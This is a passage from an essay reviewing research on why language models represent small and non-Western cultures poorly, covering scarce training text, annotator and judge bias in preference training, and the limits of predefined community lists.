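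*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) connected such counts to a model's output. The researchers had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality was probably eating or wearing, 300 times for each of 110 cultures. To decide whether the model had learned to associate an item such as miso soup with a culture, they searched the training data for documents that linked the two and were mainly about that culture. They then calculated these documents' share of all documents mentioning the item. If one culture's share was far higher than the others', they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

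Cultures with more documents had more memorised items. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. Nigeria was among the five cultures with the most memorised foods, which fits the earlier finding that it is under-represented rather than absent.

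The method itself may create part of this correlation. A culture that appears in more documents will tend to appear alongside any given item in more of them, so it is more likely to stand out. Still, the classifications agreed fairly well with the judgments of people born in eight of the cultures.

Memorised items made up about 4% of the food responses and under 1% of the clothing responses. Most responses named things that the model produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken or T-shirts. These answers are uninformative but not necessarily wrong, since people in most countries wear T-shirts.

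Studies of factual knowledge give a better idea of how accuracy varies with the amount of training text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions rose with the logarithm of how often the subject appeared in training. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) divided Bengali terms into five groups by popularity and found that six models generally did better on the more popular ones. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million, so 90 new documents about a little-known custom could help a lot.

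Somebody would have to collect those documents on purpose, because an ordinary web crawl would need to grow about tenfold to find them by chance. This may be why *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare facts as needing disproportionately more data. Models may also need a minimum amount of text about something to retain it. Li and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues in which models repeatedly forgot facts during pretraining and retained only those that recurred soon enough. A model might therefore retain nothing about a custom mentioned three times in trillions of words.

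More mentions don't always help, either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out Arab foods, drinks, names and places from short passages. The models did best on words that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus. They often did worse on words that appeared fewer than ten times, and in Arabic they did much worse on words that appeared more than a million times. Many of the most common words had a second meaning. For example, the name of the dish makloube is also the Arabic word for "flipped", so a high count doesn't mean there is a lot of text about the dish. The drop therefore doesn't show that models can have too much text about a culture.

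These studies concern objects and facts. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) studied values in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They put 94 World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, asking each model to answer as a citizen of a given country, in its language, for 21 pairings of country and language. The language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's error rate and 44% in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

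The size of this effect is doubtful. Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it missed the survey average by at least half of that average, so a one-point miss is an error when the average is 2, but only a miss of four points or more is an error when the average is 8. They also dropped Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite having a great deal of text, and this probably strengthened the correlation. Countries whose languages have many websites also tend to be richer and closer to Western opinion, so the result could come partly from models defaulting to Western opinions.

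### Whether other cultures' text can substitute

When a model lacks text about one culture, it often uses what it learned about another. In tests by Li and colleagues, 11% of the food responses and 4% of the clothing responses were items memorised for a different culture. The more a culture appeared in documents about food or clothing, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures, with rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. Answers about cultures with fewer documents about food included more dishes from other cultures.

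Some borrowing produces a wrong answer, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. But the count of borrowed answers also includes biryani for a Pakistani neighbour, which is reasonable because Pakistanis eat a lot of biryani. It was counted because the model had memorised biryani as Indian. Borrowing works when two cultures share the item, but fails when writers merely mention the cultures together, as they do Japan and Korea in articles about Asian fashion.

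Values may transfer better than clothes. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) used survey data to calculate the share of people in several countries who favoured various positions on work, family, religion and politics. For most pairs of countries, these shares correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95, so one country's answers would give a fair idea of which positions are popular in another.

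A correlation that high can still hide the most important differences. Two countries could agree on fifty topics and take opposite sides on abortion, and the correlation would barely drop. The countries compared also have plenty of contact with one another, so the figures may not apply to an isolated people. Text from other cultures probably represents a culture's widely shared views adequately but its distinctive ones poorly, and a model trained only on that text can't distinguish between the two.

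### Language ability and cultural fit

If too little text were the whole problem, a model that had mastered a language should also represent its speakers well. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Without naming a country, they prompted the models in each language to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real surveys.

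They then estimated how this cultural fit changed with a model's scores on language benchmarks. For Gemma, higher scores went with a better fit in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relation was positive in English (a coefficient of 0.11), negative in Dutch (−0.19), and too uncertain in Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01) to tell whether it was positive or negative. Sahu and colleagues cite the paper as finding no correlation, but the result is better described as inconsistent.

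With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change the result. The results were also noisy, because the models' answers varied with the wording of the prompt. A model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only until a model is fairly competent, after which other things matter more. That would explain why the smaller Gemma models benefited more clearly. It would also mean that scarcity of text could still matter a great deal in languages that models handle badly, but none of the four languages tested is in that group.

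The best fit was only about 0.4, even counting the tests in English, and too little text can hardly explain a poor match with English speakers.

Low scores in low-resource languages can have causes other than missing cultural knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. They asked questions about the local culture and general questions that need no local knowledge, each in both English and the local language. On general questions, the models did better in English throughout. The average gap was large enough that a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language.

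On cultural questions the gap was much smaller, and it reversed when averaged over the four languages with the most digital resources (Arabic, Chinese, French and Japanese). Switching from English to Telugu or Nepali, the tested languages with the fewest digital resources, lowered the models' estimated ability by 1.22 points on general questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 0.95-point difference as the advantage of accessing local knowledge in the local language. They found such an advantage in 98% of model-language pairs, and it was no larger for languages with more text.

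So a weak score in Nepali may partly reflect the model's poor command of the language. But this measure compares two ways of questioning the same model and doesn't show how much the model knows about Nepal. A model could know very little about the country and still recall what it knows more easily in Nepali. The questions also came largely from exams and similar sources, and a model that can answer them may not know what people value.

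### Indian models that lean toward American opinion

Developers in several countries have built regional models by training on local languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models for India with six general ones, including GPT-4o. It used the Inglehart-Welzel map of values, 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and the CulturalBench and NormAd tests of customs.

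The Indian models were no closer to Indian opinion than the general ones. With the standard prompt, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the six Indian models was. On the opinion questions, none of them leaned significantly toward Indian answers, and three leaned toward American ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four Indian models with the general models they were built on. The table gives their accuracy on CulturalBench questions about India.

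| General model | Indian model built on it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra 7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata 7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta 8B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M 24B | 81% | 79% |

Only 46 questions were about India, so a change of two or three points amounts to about one question. The fall for Gajendra is harder to dismiss, and so is Sarvam-M's drop in accuracy on Indian etiquette in NormAd, from 61% to 35%, when the prompt named only the country.

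Agarwal and colleagues attribute these failures to a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by adding such text, and one of their own results is evidence against it. They had 115 Indian participants write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M. When the essay was about a favourite food or public figure, 92% of the model's first suggestions were not Indian. When the prompt mentioned that the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian, although the descriptions stayed generic. The model had evidently learned about Indian foods and public figures but did not suggest them by default.

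### Text in a language and text about its speakers' values

The Indian models had been trained on more Hindi text, but much of it contained little about India. According to Agarwal and colleagues, almost every Indian model they studied relied on fine-tuning data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the model's mostly Western pretraining data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Indian languages. Like the Ankave Bible, these translations add text in a language without describing how its speakers live.

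Original local writing may not state local values either. Sahu and colleagues found that facts and general cultural references were the most common kinds of cultural content in every dataset they tagged. They suggest this helps models do better on trivia-like tests than on tests of unstated preferences and social behaviour. A thousand articles about Diwali could explain when it falls and what people eat without mentioning who is expected to visit whom.

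People also tend not to write down what everyone around them already knows, which researchers call reporting bias. In many parts of India it is rude to pass food with the left hand. An Indian writing for other Indians has little reason to mention this, but a guidebook for foreigners probably will. In one NormAd story, a guest passes the salt with her left hand. The general Mistral model correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M, which is built on it, did not. One example proves little, but the result fits the idea that the rule appears mainly in English text for outsiders.

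A model can learn some unstated norms indirectly. If characters in Hindi novels apologise for using the left hand, the model has evidence of the rule even though no sentence states it. Learning a norm this way probably takes far more text than learning it from a direct statement, which puts cultures with little writing at a further disadvantage. A few pages in which members of a culture explain their own rules could therefore teach a model more about those rules than many pages of ordinary prose.

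Nobody has established how much text is enough. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much culturally grounded data a model needs. *Self-Alignment* (2024) included only languages with at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, assuming that models would have seen enough of them, but it didn't measure that threshold. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) hypothesizes that performance depends both on how much text about a culture exists in a given language and on how well the training data cover that language. If so, there is no single threshold, and the same thousand pages about the Ankave might help more in English than in Ankave.

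### What scarcity leaves unexplained

Scarcity explains well why models lack facts about little-known cultures and borrow answers from better-known ones. For a people like the Sentinelese, it may be a sufficient explanation. It explains less well why models trained on much the same web differ. The link between websites and errors was far weaker for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 Turbo, partly because GPT-4o made more errors in languages with plenty of text, especially American English. Rystrøm and colleagues found that five of their six models matched American values better than local ones when prompted in Dutch, but only three did so in Danish, even though Danish has about a quarter as many speakers.

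The clearest example is a question about military rule. In the survey used by Agarwal and colleagues, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans called it a very bad way to govern a country, while 30% of Indians called it very good. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. If the model had only lacked Indian text and used American opinion instead, that probability should have been near 63%. Because its answer was more one-sided than either country's, something besides a shortage of text, such as post-training, seems to have narrowed the model's range of answers.

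## The second explanation: a tilt toward Western and English-language sources

A model can learn what the people of a culture think and still leave it out of its answers, because other text outweighs what it learned or later training suppresses it. This tilt can come from the web text it trains on, the people who judge its answers, the answers they choose between, and the language models that often judge in their place.

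### Web text and the default answer

English pages outnumber Arabic ones by about 60 to 1 in Common Crawl, but a model can still learn from the Arabic pages. Pretraining rewards it for predicting each page in context, so a large model can learn that an American page about office hours assumes a Saturday-Sunday weekend and that a page from Cairo does not.

The imbalance should matter most when the prompt gives no clue about the culture. An Egyptian who asks in English for a work schedule may get the American weekend, even if mentioning Cairo would have produced the right days. *CuMA* attributes the Western slant of language models to unbalanced pretraining text and to annotators who resemble one another, but it cites earlier work for both claims and tests neither.

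### Averaging and mean collapse

Suppose that a model has to give a single number, from 0 to 1, for how acceptable some practice is. In 95% of its data the answer is 0.8. In the other 5%, which comes from one culture, the answer is 0.2. If training minimises squared error, the model settles on the x that minimises

0.95 × (0.8 − x)² + 0.05 × (0.2 − x)²

which is the weighted average, 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. That is 0.03 away from the majority's answer and 0.57 away from the minority's.

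Adding text reduces the error only slowly. If the smaller culture had ten times as much text and the rest stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 0.59, still 0.39 too high. A model that could estimate each group separately would get both right with the original 5%. The error in this example therefore comes from using one estimate for everyone, not from a lack of text.

*CuMA* proves a more general version, the "mean collapse" theorem. It models each group's values as a bell curve, so the values of a whole population form several peaks. The single bell curve that best fits the population is always centred on the average of the groups' centres, weighted by group size. The best fit is the one with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is what ordinary training minimises.

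This is true however close together the groups are, but the damage depends on the distance between them. For two groups of equal size whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the ratio of people at the midpoint to people at either peak is about

2 × exp(−δ²/8)

When δ is 6, the ratio is about 0.02, so for every fifty people who hold one group's typical view, only about one holds the view at the centre of the model's curve. The model is therefore wrong about what people typically believe, and it is also vague because the curve has to widen to cover both groups.

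The theorem makes the strong assumption that the model can have only one peak. *CuMA* calls this a proxy, and a language model doesn't have to satisfy it. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so it can learn to answer 0.8 in 95% of cases and 0.2 in 5%, with nothing in between. It can also answer 0.2 when the user names the smaller culture in the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a prompted language model must collapse to the mean.

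The experimental evidence for mean collapse is indirect. *CuMA* measured the entropy of models' survey predictions and found about 1.38 for models with ordinary adapters, compared with 1.17 for its own system, which uses different adapters for different groups. It interprets the higher entropy as hedging between cultures, but a spread-out prediction is correct when people with the same background disagree. Some of the extra spread was probably error, because the system's predictions were also closer to the real answers, with an earth mover's distance of 0.19 instead of 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B. But that error could have had causes other than averaging across cultures.

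A standard reward model fits the theorem's assumption better, because it gives each answer one score regardless of who is asking. If 95% of raters score an answer at 0.8 and 5% score it at 0.2, a reward model fitted to those scores by squared error gives the answer 0.77 for everyone. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores, but they too merge all raters into one ranking, as the Borda count result showed. Averaging is therefore a more convincing account of preference training than of pretraining, and its effect depends on who the raters are.

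### Who the annotators are

Some widely used preference datasets come from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from Anthropic with 169,352 comparisons, all in English. Of its 115 annotators, 28 made most of the comparisons. Even if those 28 had been a random sample of humanity, there would have been a 75% chance that none of them belonged to a given group making up 1% of the world's population. The dataset also doesn't separate the choices by annotator, so a developer can't give a minority's choices more weight. PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most diverse earlier dataset, has 1,500 annotators, but 99% of its comparisons are in English.

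Annotators can affect how a model handles a culture even when the training data includes plenty of text from that culture. In Iran, for example, good manners can require refusing an offer several times before accepting it, a custom called taarof. A model trained on text about taarof might suggest such a refusal to a user writing to an Iranian host. An annotator who has never heard of the custom would probably prefer a plain acceptance, and training on that preference would make the refusal less likely.

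Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much raters' backgrounds affect their ratings. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

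The rater's country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities. The two countries were the United States and Germany, both rich and Western, so this result is weak evidence about annotators in Lagos or Dhaka. It suggests that hiring annotators in a second country won't necessarily bring in different judgments, while hiring a different mix of people in the same country might.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The effects are small, but they show that the choice of annotators affects a model's behaviour. The experiment did not compare German with American ratings.

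The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating for each answer by 0.229, and training on the majority's rating by only 0.158. Keeping every rating gives a model more examples than majority voting does, but averaging doesn't, so the number of examples can't explain why averaging did better. If three people rate an answer 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2, but the average is 3, which reflects the third person's disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, not cultural fit, but the same arithmetic would apply to a single annotator from a minority culture.

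### Why annotators can't choose an answer that nobody offers

Diverse annotators are of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Developers usually sample the candidate answers from a model, and if all four are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the one they dislike least. The model then learns from whatever separates the four answers, such as length or warmth, and nothing about faith.

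To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and showed each participant 20 of them. Each request came with four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most requests used one of the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which side of the middle answer each reply fell on.

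In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but spread in every direction. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human scores. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied.

The 41% figure is rough. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices, so even people with identical tastes would have scored somewhat differently. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which may have hidden some agreement between people and models. Neither problem affects the finding that all 21 models leaned the same way, because that finding depends only on the models' answers.

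Calling this lean "Western" is slightly inaccurate. People's preferences on these everyday requests varied widely within each country but little between countries, so the models also failed to match many Americans. The lean was weaker when requests were in French, Italian or Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values, so these models had evidently learned more than their English answers show.

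This tilt leaves annotators with little to choose from. On average across the models, when a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. If every answer had the same chance of expressing traditional values, 15% would mean that about one answer in 25 did, and an annotator would have to read about 22 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one.

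Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer resources, called negatively correlated sampling. Once a set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. To do this, they asked a single model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

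They then tested whether models could learn more from these sets. Using requests from PRISM, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred one kind of value, such as traditional ones. They compared three sources of candidate answers:

- Llama 3.3 70B, sampled independently
- the 21 models that supplied PRISM's original answers, also sampled independently
- Llama 3.3 70B, with the instruction to write diverse answers together

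The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on each dataset, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The judge preferred models trained on independently sampled answers to the originals only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. It preferred models trained on the diverse sets about 70% to 90% of the time. A single model with the right instruction therefore gave better training data than 21 models sampled independently.

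GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. This is reasonable for comparing the three sources, because any error in GPT-4o's judgment affects all of them. But the win rates measure how well the models did by GPT-4o's standards, and human annotators would be less consistent.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The dataset is far broader than the earlier ones, but all four languages have a great deal of text, so the results may not carry over to languages with little text.

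### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to choose between answers because it is cheaper than paying people. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, for example. If the model making the choices has the same tilt as the models it judges, it will tend to choose the answers they already give, with no human annotator to disagree.

A judge can do better when the developer tells it which value to look for. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly identified which answer was more traditional or more secular 80% to 84% of the time, depending on the language, and was right 88% to 91% of the time on survival and self-expression. These are broad values with a large literature, and a judge would probably be less accurate at recognising the values of one small people.

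*CuMA* gave GPT-4o a harder task in part of its training, which was to decide which of two answers better suited a user with a given demographic profile. Its verdict became the reward. A judge model can base this decision only on its own picture of the group. If that picture is of Russians appealing to Orthodox morality, training will reward answers that do so, even if the model being trained had learned from Russian text that many Russians would not. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched those of five expert annotators on 100 examples, but the annotators could share GPT-4o's stereotypes.

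GPT-4o-mini, the judge that scored the fine-tuned models, may also have influenced the results on American and German raters. Black participants had rated answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on their ratings scored 4.6 points lower on emotional awareness. This may be because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the White participants'. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that sample is too small to rule out a five-point bias.

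### Whether post-training favours Western opinion

If the annotators, candidates and judges tilt a model toward the West, post-training should increase its distance from non-Western opinion more than its distance from Western opinion. The published comparisons don't clearly show this. In the tests of Llama 2 13B described earlier, post-training increased the model's distance from Japanese respondents by 0.15 and from American respondents by 0.16.

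In the *Modular Pluralism* tests, the pretrained version of this model was also slightly closer to Nigerian respondents than to American ones. This may be because its probabilities were widely spread, but the result doesn't suggest that the pretrained model started out closer to Americans than to everyone else.

The better-documented effect of post-training is narrowing, which affects every country where opinion is divided but can hurt some much more than others. For example, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians called military rule very bad. Suppose a pretrained model gave "very bad" a probability of 40%, which is 23 points from both countries. If post-training then raised the probability to 98%, as in Sarvam-M's answer, the model would be 35 points from the Americans and 81 points from the Indians. The distance would grow by 12 points for the Americans and by 58 points, nearly five times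 as much, for the Indians.

An average over many questions could hide this, because narrowing may favour a different country on each question. Japanese and American respondents also gave fairly similar answers to begin with, so comparing them is a poor test. A better test would compare pretrained and post-trained versions of several recent models across many countries, and report separate results for the questions on which those countries disagree most.

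### What removing a tilt can restore

In the averaging example, a developer could correct the tilt by giving the smaller culture's data more weight. Counting it 19 times would move the estimate from 0.77 to 0.5, and fitting a separate estimate for that culture would give exactly 0.2. Both corrections need some data from the culture. Without any, the developer would be multiplying zero by 19 and would have nothing to fit, so the model's best guess would still be 0.8.

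A culture with very little text is only slightly better off than one with none, because giving its few texts extra weight in training also magnifies whatever is unrepresentative in them. For example, training a model on an Ankave gospel a thousand times would only make its Ankave answers more like scripture.

Negatively correlated sampling has the same limit. Llama could write traditional answers when asked for variety because its training data contained many of them. If someone asked it for four different Ankave views of a quarrel, it would presumably assemble all four from the customs of other peoples. An Ankave annotator would then have no answer that fit their view, like the religious annotator given four secular answers.

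Annotators could avoid this problem by writing an answer themselves. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better reply when none of the candidates suited them. Such an answer can contain something no model has learned, but it is new data from the community, so it addresses scarcity as well as tilt.

For a culture with a moderate amount of text, a developer can test whether the model has already learned about it before paying for more text. They could name the culture in the prompt, switch to its language, ask for several views at once, or ask the model to recognise a typical answer instead of producing one. If any of these brings the answers closer to what members of the culture say, the model had learned something that its default answers left out. This happened with the Indian essay suggestions and with the fine-tuned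 models that regained the opposing end of a value scale after training on recognition questions.

If none of these changes helps, the knowledge may be missing or just harder to reach, and collecting new text becomes the better option. Persian would suit this test well because it has a lot of pretraining text, little annotated data, and an Iranian national survey to check the answers against. The test isn't possible for the Ankave, who have no such survey data.

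## The third explanation: communities listed in advance

A developer building a pool of community models must first choose which communities to include. People from any other community get a model made for a different one, even if their own community has written a great deal. Under the advance-listing explanation, this choice causes the poor results, whereas under the other two the cause is the training data.

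### What a fixed list gets wrong

The simplest error is leaving a group out, as a list of countries leaves out the Kurds. A list can also lump different peoples together, as the continent-level community models did. And it usually assigns each person to one group, although most people belong to several.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual way of combining groups, a weighted average, works only if the groups don't overlap. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 40 speak a minority language, 50 practise a minority religion, and 30 do both. Among those 30, 90% agree with a statement, while only 10% of everybody else does, so 34 villagers agree in all. A pool might have entries for the language group (70% agree), the religious group (58%) and the 40 people in neither (10%). Weighting each entry by its size would give an estimate of 47% instead of 34%, because it would count the 30 people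 twice.

Giving every combination of traits its own entry avoids the double counting but soon leaves too few survey respondents per entry. Splitting 1,200 respondents by two sexes, five age groups and four religions makes 40 combinations, with an average of 30 people in each.

A group left off the list also tends to stay off. Developers may use the same list to decide whose writing to collect, whom to hire as annotators and which groups' scores to report. A bad score for a listed group may prompt someone to look for more data, but an unlisted group has no score, so nothing prompts anyone to collect its data. The next developer then finds none and leaves the group out again.

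The effect of listing communities in advance is hard to separate from the effect of scarce text. For *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on questions and answers from Reddit forums for 14 countries, choosing the forums by how much data was available. A country may be missing from that list because it has too little text, at least on Reddit. The listing explanation is more convincing for the Kurds, who have a good deal of text but no entry.

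One advantage of lists is that people can check them. Wu and Bodhwani argue that explicit groups such as countries are most useful for stating whose answers count as correct and for auditing a model against those answers. A Kurdish user who reads a list of countries can see that Kurds are missing and complain. The same user would find it much harder to notice that a system with no list serves Kurds badly.

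### Stateless peoples and diasporas

An entry for the Kurds would help, but the same problem would recur within that entry. Most Kurds in Turkey speak Kurmanji and write it in the Latin alphabet, while many in Iraq and Iran speak Central Kurdish and write it in a form of the Arabic script. They have also lived under different governments for about a century. A community model trained mainly on Central Kurdish text would describe people in Erbil better than people in Diyarbakır, and the label "Kurds" would hide the difference.

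A diaspora has the opposite problem, because more than one entry fits it. A Turkish family in Berlin could use the entry for Turkey or the one for Germany, and blending them isn't necessarily better. If 80% of people in Turkey and 40% of people in Germany agreed with a statement, an equal blend would predict 60% for Turkish Germans. The true share could lie well outside the range from 40% to 80%, because people who emigrate are not a random sample of the country they leave, and their children grow up in circumstances that neither population shares.

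Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much country and personal background each matter. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without naming any group. They then gave each of about 50,000 respondents in 30 countries a score from 0 to 1 for how close their answers were to each model's.

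A respondent's country of residence explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics combined, including religion, income, education and migration background. Country and personal characteristics together explained between 28% and 43%. A list of countries therefore misses much of the variation, as does a list of demographic groups that ignores where people live.

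Some of the groups that a list of countries leaves out had lower scores. Muslims were 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any demographic group, and people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below it. Respondents whose families had immigrated from outside the West also scored slightly below average. These gaps are smaller than the 0.09 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the best- and worst-matched countries, so in Europe a developer might reasonably start with countries and then add other groups.

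How much each factor matters depends on the questions, though. On 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who seeks adventure or follows tradition, country mattered much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set of questions may partly reflect each country's politics and media. If so, a diaspora might differ from its country of origin on current issues but resemble it on personal values, although the study didn't test this.

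### Groups that reject the label given them

Some people object to the entry a list puts them in. Many Yazidis, a religious minority from northern Iraq who mostly speak Kurmanji, don't consider themselves Kurds, but others do. Whoever writes the list has to settle the question for them, either by language, which would count them all as Kurds, or by religion, which would separate them all from Kurds.

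The choice of name can matter even when the group's boundaries are clear. The Sámi of northern Scandinavia generally reject the older name "Lapps", which outsiders gave them. Text that uses the older name probably comes mostly from outsiders, so a persona prompt containing it may lead the model to give an outsider's view.

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that communities should decide how to define themselves. They imagine a video game in which each group trains an adapter to portray its own members, then licenses the adapter to the studio. The group could withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline. Members who disagreed with the portrayal could form a subgroup and train their own adapter. As a precedent, they point to Māori communities that collected data about themselves and controlled its use through licences.

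Peter and Devlin also warn against constructing missing groups by combining parts of others. A developer with one adapter for elderly people and another for working-class people might combine them to portray someone who is both. They expect that this would often miss what is particular to elderly working-class people, such as a wariness of authority, and would give the developer an excuse not to consult them.

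Their cases are hypothetical, and the European results give the argument only limited support. Wightman and colleagues compared a statistical model that added up the effects of country and background with one that could also learn the effects of combinations. For nearly all the language models, the second predicted respondents' scores only slightly better, so large groups may be fairly predictable from the separate effects of country and background. Small groups could still be exceptions, because a few hundred respondents hardly affect a result averaged over 50,000 people. The scores also measured respondents' closeness to a language model, not their values themselves.

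Removing the list would not settle the objection. A listed community can ask the developer to take it off the list or to stop using the adapter built for it. With a persona method, any user can type the community's name and get an imitation, and the community has no one it can ask to stop.

### Inferring groups from people's choices

Another approach is to let the groups emerge from preference data. A simple version works like this:

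1. Create several reward models that start out slightly different.
2. For each annotator, find the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing.

Nobody has to name a group, and a few choices are enough to place a person in one. Suppose one group prefers a reply that mentions faith 80% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If an annotator picks such a reply in eight out of ten comparisons, that record is about 4,000 (4^6) times as likely under the first group's preferences as under the second's. A Yazidi or a Turkish German could therefore get suitable answers without choosing a label.

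Like Sorensen's value profiles, this method groups people by their judgments. But it requires records of who made each choice, which the Anthropic dataset described earlier lacks.

Inferring groups still requires annotators from each group. If no Ankave person made any of the choices, no reward model can learn from Ankave preferences. The method would assign an Ankave user to the closest existing group or to a blend of several, which has the same limits as a blend of community models.

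Having a few annotators may not be enough either. In Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues collected, annotators made about 65 comparisons each on average, so five members of a small people would contribute about 325 out of more than 233,000. If a developer asked for four groups, these five would probably not appear as a separate group. Asking for 400 might separate them, but would also produce many groups that reflect only chance. Choosing the number of groups is a milder form of listing communities in advance, because it limits how many there can be but doesn't specify which ones.

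The inferred groups also needn't be cultural. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences on everyday requests vary mostly within countries, so groups inferred from such data would probably mix people from different countries. Some might consist of people who like short answers. This may be the right way to divide people for those requests, but it doesn't show that the system represents any particular community. Wu and Bodhwani therefore leave inferred groups out of their main classification of studies unless the researchers also state whose real answers define success.

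### Describing a culture instead of listing it

*Zhyper* tests advance listing unusually directly by comparing a version with a list to a version without one. Both versions adapt a later release of Mistral 7B Instruct, the open model used for the original community models.

Zhyper trains a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, A and B, once for all cultures and places a short row of adjustable numbers between them:

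ΔW = A · diag(z) · B

ΔW is the change to the weights, and z contains eight numbers, each of which strengthens or weakens one component of the adapter. A second, smaller network produces a different z for each culture and each place in the model where the adapter acts. By default, this comes to 512 numbers per culture for a model of this size.

The list version specifies the culture to the small network with a "one-hot" code, a row of 14 digits with a 1 in the chosen country's position and 0 everywhere else. Nigeria has no position, so the system can't serve it. The text version replaces the code with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a written description. Anyone can write a description of Nigeria, and the small network will turn its embedding into a setting.

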